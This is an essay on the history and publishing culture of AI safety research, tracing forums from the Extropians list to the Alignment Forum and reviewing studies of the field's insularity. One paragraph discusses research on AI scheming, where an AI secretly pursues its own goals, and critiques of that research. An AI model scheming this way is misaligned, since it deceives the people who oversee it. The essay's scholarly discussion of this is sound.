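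McDermott had questioned the same assumption, and Thorstad made a much stronger case against it. A defender could reply that the number of human researchers has grown slowly, while people could copy artificial ones almost at once, so a huge increase in effort might make up for harder problems. Nobody had the evidence to settle this in 1965 or 2010. Thorstad's objection is also weaker against arguments that don't depend on an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser's four steps of 2012 would still give people a reason to work on safety even if machines took many decades to overtake us.

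Other critics objected to the values of the people who founded the field. Beard and Torres divide its history into three waves. The first was openly transhumanist and expected technology to create a kind of utopia. The second grew out of longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to people who may live in the far future. The third came from contact with fields such as disaster studies and environmental science. On this account, transhumanism was an embarrassing association that also shaped how the first researchers chose and defined their subject.

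Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made a similar criticism in "Democratising Risk", a 2021 preprint. They argued that the most influential approach to existential risk combined transhumanism, longtermism and a form of utilitarianism, and that few people share all three. Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to the potential of intelligent life, so anyone using it needs some idea of what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study human extinction separately from particular ideas about the best possible future, and to use a wider range of methods.

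The critics have a good point about Bostrom's definition of existential risk. A reader who sees nothing wrong with a simple, stable society that never settles space has no reason to accept his "crunch" as a disaster comparable to extinction. But the criticism doesn't affect Good's argument about machines, and people can want to prevent human extinction without being transhumanists or utilitarians. Leslie, for instance, belonged to neither the transhumanist circle nor the later longtermist movement.

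### More capable machines

The most important converts of the 2020s were researchers who had helped create modern AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. He said he had once expected machines to take thirty to fifty years or longer to become more intelligent than people, but no longer thought so. Bengio, who had suggested in 2015 that progress in AI might stall, also began to warn of the dangers. In May 2023, both signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

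Hofstadter is an even better test because he had known the arguments for so long. He organised the Stanford symposium in 2000 and remained sceptical until 2023, when he changed his mind after seeing what language models could do. Good's reasoning had not changed in the meantime, and better outlets had been available since 2010. For these three men, progress in AI is a much more likely explanation than the standing of any journal or publisher.

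Some experts took the risk seriously before they saw such progress. Russell was already warning about superintelligence in 2014, when the best AI programs were far weaker, and he had included the possibility of human extinction in his textbook in 2003. Karnofsky also changed his mind before modern chatbots existed. Later converts could draw on arguments about goals and control that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had worked out years before.

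In September 2026 Hinton and Bengio published a paper on an intelligence explosion with co-authors including Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Good's original article had attracted little notice, but researchers and governments were unlikely to ignore these authors, wherever they published. Pachocki and Clark work for companies that profit when people believe AI is becoming extremely powerful, so their support is weaker evidence for the argument than that of Hinton and Bengio, who had both once doubted that such AI was near.

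## Did this way of publishing shape how the field writes and checks its work?

This way of publishing shaped the theoretical side of the field most. A well-documented chain of people and websites connects the Extropians list to the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers post ideas for one another to criticise. (*Alignment* is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.) Most experimental work on AI safety now comes out as preprints and conference papers, as in the rest of machine learning, and the outlets of the 1990s have influenced it much less.

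Like contributors to those earlier outlets, writers in the field today publish long essays on their own websites, coin terms and taxonomies, state personal probabilities, revise texts after publication, and rely on comment threads instead of referees. But some of these habits also spread through machine learning and the internet in general, so the resemblance alone doesn't prove that they came from those outlets.

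### From the Extropians to the Alignment Forum

The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first message on Yudkowsky's SL4 list to 6 February 2000. In *My recollection of how this all got started*, an early member describes following Yudkowsky there from the Extropians list and eventually accepting his view that advanced AI would be dangerous by default. Activity on the list declined after a couple of years, and some members moved to a chat channel.

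According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky grew frustrated with how list members reasoned and largely stopped posting so he could work on AI safety himself. When that went more slowly than he wanted, he decided to teach other people the reasoning skills he thought the research required. He did this on *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog that began in November 2006. Hanson was the other main author, and an early copy of the site also lists Bostrom as a contributor.

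In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong with his posts from *Overcoming Bias*, which Hanson kept as his own blog. LessWrong's history dates the move to February, while the EA Forum dates it to early March. Some of LessWrong's first users came from SL4.

LessWrong was busiest between 2011 and 2013 and had declined badly by 2016. A full-time team relaunched it in late 2017, and Bloom (2019) wrote in *A brief history of LessWrong* that the team had ambitions well beyond maintaining a blog. The team also built the Alignment Forum. According to the EA Forum, they announced a test version on 10 July 2018 and launched the site on 29 October, replacing a smaller forum that dated from about 2015.

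When the AI Alignment Forum launched, its developers explained why they had not started a journal. They wrote that "two decades ago" they might have put their effort into a journal or conference, but that an online forum could provide faster and more comprehensive peer review. Bostrom and Pearce had started a journal two decades earlier, in 1998, but most of the discussion still took place by email.

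### How the Alignment Forum admits authors

The forum had between 50 and 100 members when it opened, and still did when its developers updated their guide in 2021. Members can post without review, and they can also promote other people's posts from LessWrong. AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* describes the usual way in:

1. A newcomer writes about alignment on LessWrong, where many forum members will see it.
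2. A member or administrator promotes a post to the Alignment Forum, and the author can then join the discussion of it there.
3. If this keeps happening and several members are excited by the work, the administrators may offer membership.

Working on alignment professionally is not enough to become a member of the AI Alignment Forum. Since August 2021, non-members have also been able to submit posts directly, but they may wait a few days for a decision. The forum shares accounts with LessWrong, and everything on the forum also appears there. According to the forum, each site keeps its own score of the votes a person's posts have received.

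Admission was less orderly in practice. When asked why one applicant had succeeded, a moderator listed several routes, including writing good comments on LessWrong, attending certain events, and having a name he recognised from good work on alignment. In 2021, *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* described a "long and opaque process" that had ended in refusal. Its author had helped write summaries of 70 papers on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model, but could not answer comments on them at the forum. A commenter replied that the trouble arose partly because the applicant had gone through someone only loosely involved with the forum.

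Journal referees assess individual papers, often without knowing who wrote them, whereas the Alignment Forum mostly assesses people, and its members can post without further approval. Hanson had recruited reviewers for the *Journal of Transhumanism* in a similar way, by looking for evidence of ability other than a university position. Both methods let in talented outsiders but also favour people who already take part in the community.

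The members' interests had changed since the 1990s. Before the launch, 34 people invited to test the forum rated how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, on a scale from 1 (once a year) to 5 (about a third of the posts they saw). New theoretical research on alignment scored 4.4, and new research using machine learning scored 4.2. Ordinary forecasting of when human-level AI would arrive, the main subject of Bostrom's and Moravec's papers in 1998, scored 2.2.

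### What researchers publish, and where

The most detailed comparison of the forum with preprints is now four years old. For *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv, the main preprint server for physics and computer science. They used a language model to convert each title and abstract into numbers representing its meaning, then had a program sort the articles into five groups.

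| Group | Subject | Articles | Usual outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Basic concepts and formal theory | 988 | Alignment Forum |
| Value alignment | Working out what people want and stopping AI from acting against it | 670 | Alignment Forum |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | arXiv |
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment | 567 | arXiv |
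| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics | 383 | Alignment Forum |

So theorists mostly used the forum, and experimental researchers mostly used arXiv. Kirchner and colleagues admit that choosing five groups was partly subjective, but the difference between the two outlets fits the forum's history. The foundations group was also the oldest, and a few people wrote a disproportionate share of it. Stuart Armstrong, the most prolific, wrote or co-wrote 154 of its articles, and another leading contributor used the pseudonym "Diffractor".

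The forum did not replace preprints. In Kirchner and colleagues' initial figures, the number of arXiv papers fell sharply after 2019 while forum posts kept increasing, so researchers seemed to be leaving arXiv for the forum. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had missed recent papers, so they trained a program to recognise alignment research and ran it on arXiv's artificial intelligence section. The number of papers it found had increased about as fast as the number of posts.

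Conferences have become much more important since then. A language model classified all 55,794 papers accepted at the three largest machine learning conferences, and by its count AI safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, with one of that year's conferences still to come. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a known connection to one of the field's own organisations or funders, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026, so most of the growth came from researchers with no known connection. Interpretability was the most common subject, with 657 papers. Theoretical work on agents accounted for 27 and strategy and forecasting for 8, so papers on the questions that had occupied the Extropians were still rare at conferences.

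A genealogy of AI safety posted on LessWrong in 2026 describes a similar shift from philosophy to experiment. It lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as grants, papers and new organisations. Foundations and strategy made up 67% of events up to 2013, though that is only six of nine, and 6% from 2024 onwards. The compiler warned that the recent years were easier to document. The genealogy also dates the founding of the Singularity Institute to 2005, five years too late, and a referee who knew the field would probably have caught the error.

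### Speed and its costs

People who work on AI safety often say that journals and conferences are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, complained in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may not want to spend any time writing papers.

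These are better reasons for avoiding journals than the Singularity Institute had in 2011. AI models were not changing every few months then, and a four-month delay would hardly have made a theoretical paper obsolete. A forum post also lets critics respond while the author is still working on the problem, and anyone can read it for free.

Some of the other reasons are weaker. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the three he usually heard from safety researchers outside universities:

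- Everyone they want to talk to already works with them.
- They don't know how to write machine learning papers.
- They are too busy, and nobody wants to do it.

Muehlhauser had also said in 2011 that the institute had nobody to write its papers. The first excuse is the most worrying, because an author may never have heard of the critics they most need.

Publishing this way has led researchers to rediscover things that others already know. Specialists in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language, told Transformer that newcomers to interpretability often reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with the field's main conferences. Muehlhauser had found the same problem in Yudkowsky's essay on extrapolated volition.

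Researchers who know and agree with one another can also read too much into their results. In "Lessons from a Chimp" (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on *scheming*, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Many of the ape researchers wanted to believe their animals were using language, and saw more in the signs than was there. Summerfield and colleagues pointed out that a small, overlapping group of authors had written most of the papers claiming to find scheming, and that these authors already expected very powerful AI soon. They wanted stricter experiments but did not dismiss the danger.

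Outsiders can also find the field hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues, who were sympathetic to it, wrote that its emphasis on speed had scattered research across so many places that newcomers struggled to navigate it.

The founders of the Alignment Journal, announced in 2026, think the field has gone too far in this direction. They argue that forums avoid the delays of peer review but cannot certify quality or give research institutional standing. A later post, *An Alignment Journal*, calls the feedback on forums and preprints "extremely uneven and illegible", because only the most popular work reliably gets a thorough expert review. The founders plan to pay reviewers and to publish a *reviewer abstract* with each paper, in which a reviewer explains its main contribution, its intended readers and its weaknesses. Eight senior editors will make the final decisions on what the journal publishes,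 according to *The Alignment Journal*.

The journal announced in *An Alignment Journal* will start with theoretical work that deserves closer scrutiny than a blog post gets but is unlikely to suit a machine learning conference. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of the announcement asked whether the journal would accept very speculative philosophy, and admitted that reviewers would find such papers especially hard to judge. Editors would have had the same difficulty with a paper on superintelligence in 1998.

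### How insular is the field?

"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", which Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published in *First Monday* in 2024, describes the field as an *epistemic community*, a group with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four of its activities (web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions) and argued that these reinforce one another. A student might discover the subject on a forum, get career advice from the same community, and join an AI company while still reading research on the forum. This is a plausible account of how beliefs spread, but they did not design the study to measure how many researchers follow that path, or how their views differ from those of people who don't.

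In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how often AI safety researchers work with people in AI ethics, the study of present harms such as biased or unaccountable systems. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to find 6,442 about safety or ethics. They classified each author by the keywords in their papers and drew a network linking co-authors.

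In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field, compared with about 50% if two fields of equal size mixed at random. The share was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers. Both are lower than the overall share because each collaboration between the fields counts in both fields' totals but only once in the overall total.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the most connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields, and concluded that the fields depend on a few people to connect them. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network, not the divide. The divide may also be less clear than it appears from the 83.1% figure, since about half of the authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both fields.

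These results don't support blaming insularity on self-publishing. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and forum posts, so they studied people who submitted their work to conferences. Those people still worked mostly within their own field. Ethics researchers, who have had their own peer-reviewed conferences since 2018, were nearly as insular as safety researchers.

Safety researchers have no such conference. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the two literatures in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They took 1,770 ethics papers from the proceedings of two conferences, but to find 1,780 safety papers they had to extend an existing collection by searching the publications of 35 organisations and various individuals. They left out blog posts because these usually lack the standard information such studies need. In the remaining papers, they found that both fields were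 concerned about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They warned that when the fields ignore each other, one may "rediscover" what the other already knows.

Part of the separation comes from how people define AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field should include any research aimed at reducing harm from AI. They show that people in the field often treat catastrophic risks as central and bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. This resembles Bostrom's emphasis in 2002, although Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not trace it to him.

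Money and friendship also keep the field together. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, a large funder with roots in the effective altruism movement, has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. It also reports that many researchers in the San Francisco area live, work and socialise together. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, which makes the article's criticism of this network more credible. The close ties can make hiring easier. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, said it was much easier to consider someone he already knew than to vet a stranger.

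### Preprints and companies

A strong rival explanation for much of this is that machine learning researchers were turning away from traditional journals for their own reasons. In 2001, forty people resigned from the editorial board of the journal *Machine Learning* in support of a new journal that anyone could read free online. In 2013, a new conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations, asked authors to post their papers on arXiv and let anyone comment on them. The people who made these changes were established academics who wanted research to circulate faster, and they did not need to get the idea from the Extropians.

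By the 2020s, preprints were normal throughout machine learning. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people had usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference. Peer review had also become less reliable, with some overworked reviewers handing papers to ChatGPT. An AI safety researcher who posts a preprint today is following the custom of machine learning as a whole, and would probably do the same if LessWrong had never existed.

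Companies had another reason to publish on their own sites. According to Transformer, OpenAI and DeepMind began restricting what their researchers could publish around 2022, as they turned their research into products. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read papers before release. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would come across, and researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to be approved. Another former OpenAI researcher said claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its dangers.

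The Extropians could post whatever they liked, whereas a company reviews everything, but for the wrong things. Neither requires an independent expert to approve the work. Companies also influence conferences. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the *First Monday* issue on AI and power. They argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications.

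The rival explanation accounts well for experimental papers and company reports, but not for why theorists chose a members' forum attached to LessWrong when they could also have used arXiv. It also can't explain Krueger's list of excuses, since a researcher who doesn't know how to write a machine learning paper is not following machine learning's customs.

### Which habits people inherited

Comment threads have the best-documented link to this way of publishing. Hanson put the Vinge symposium to the Extropians list for open discussion in 1998, and he and Yudkowsky later wrote for a blog with comments. LessWrong grew out of that blog, and its team designed the Alignment Forum explicitly as a form of peer review. Open comments at machine learning conferences developed separately and usually supplement referees.

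Writers in this field have a habit of stating personal probabilities. Bostrom's "Existential Risks" gives a figure for the chance of disaster. "AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three co-authors published on their own website in April 2025, describes AI surpassing humans within a few years and includes detailed forecasts. Kokotajlo and Alexander both learned to write for this audience on the forums. Alexander had contributed regularly to LessWrong since soon after it opened, and Kirchner and colleagues found that Kokotajlo had written more articles on AI governance than anyone else in their collection. Hanson, who proposed betting on scientific questions in the 1990s, is another link between these outlets and the habit. But economists and weather forecasters also give probabilities, so the habit probably has more than one origin.

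Some of the field's long self-published essays clearly continue a 1990s practice. Yudkowsky posted "Staring into the Singularity" on his own site in 1996, then wrote the essays that started LessWrong. The connection is less clear for other authors. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, who had worked with Bostrom at Oxford, published "How Well Does RL Scale?" himself. He used companies' charts with some of the numbers removed to argue that one method of training AI by rewarding it was close to its practical limit. Six months later The Unjournal, which arranges public evaluations of research, was still considering whether to have experts assess the essay (*Team Discussion*, 2026). Ord belongs to the same circle as Yudkowsky, but academics in every subject now write long posts, so he might have published this way without Yudkowsky's example.

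*Revisable texts.* Recent work is also revised after publication, but this is mainly a resemblance to the earlier work rather than a sign of its influence. Bostrom kept adding postscripts to "How Long Before Superintelligence?", and the last one qualified its forecast. "AI 2027" added a similar note in November 2025, saying that 2027 had been its single most likely year and that its median estimates were somewhat later. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* added an update about plans to include forum posts, and a reader suggested dividing one of its categories more finely. Any website allows such revisions, and so does arXiv, which also keeps the earlier versions for readers to compare.

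The field's habit of coining terms and taxonomies is the hardest to credit to this way of publishing, because academics coin terms constantly. Bostrom's four kinds of existential disaster are an early example from the field. In January 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced *gradual disempowerment*, a slow loss of human influence as AI takes over more of the economy, culture and government. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who write about the field as university researchers, also have their own four "modes" of dealing with disagreement. Individual terms are much easier to trace than the habit. "Existential risk" came from a paper in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, and researchers now use it in journals whose editors may never have heard of the original one.
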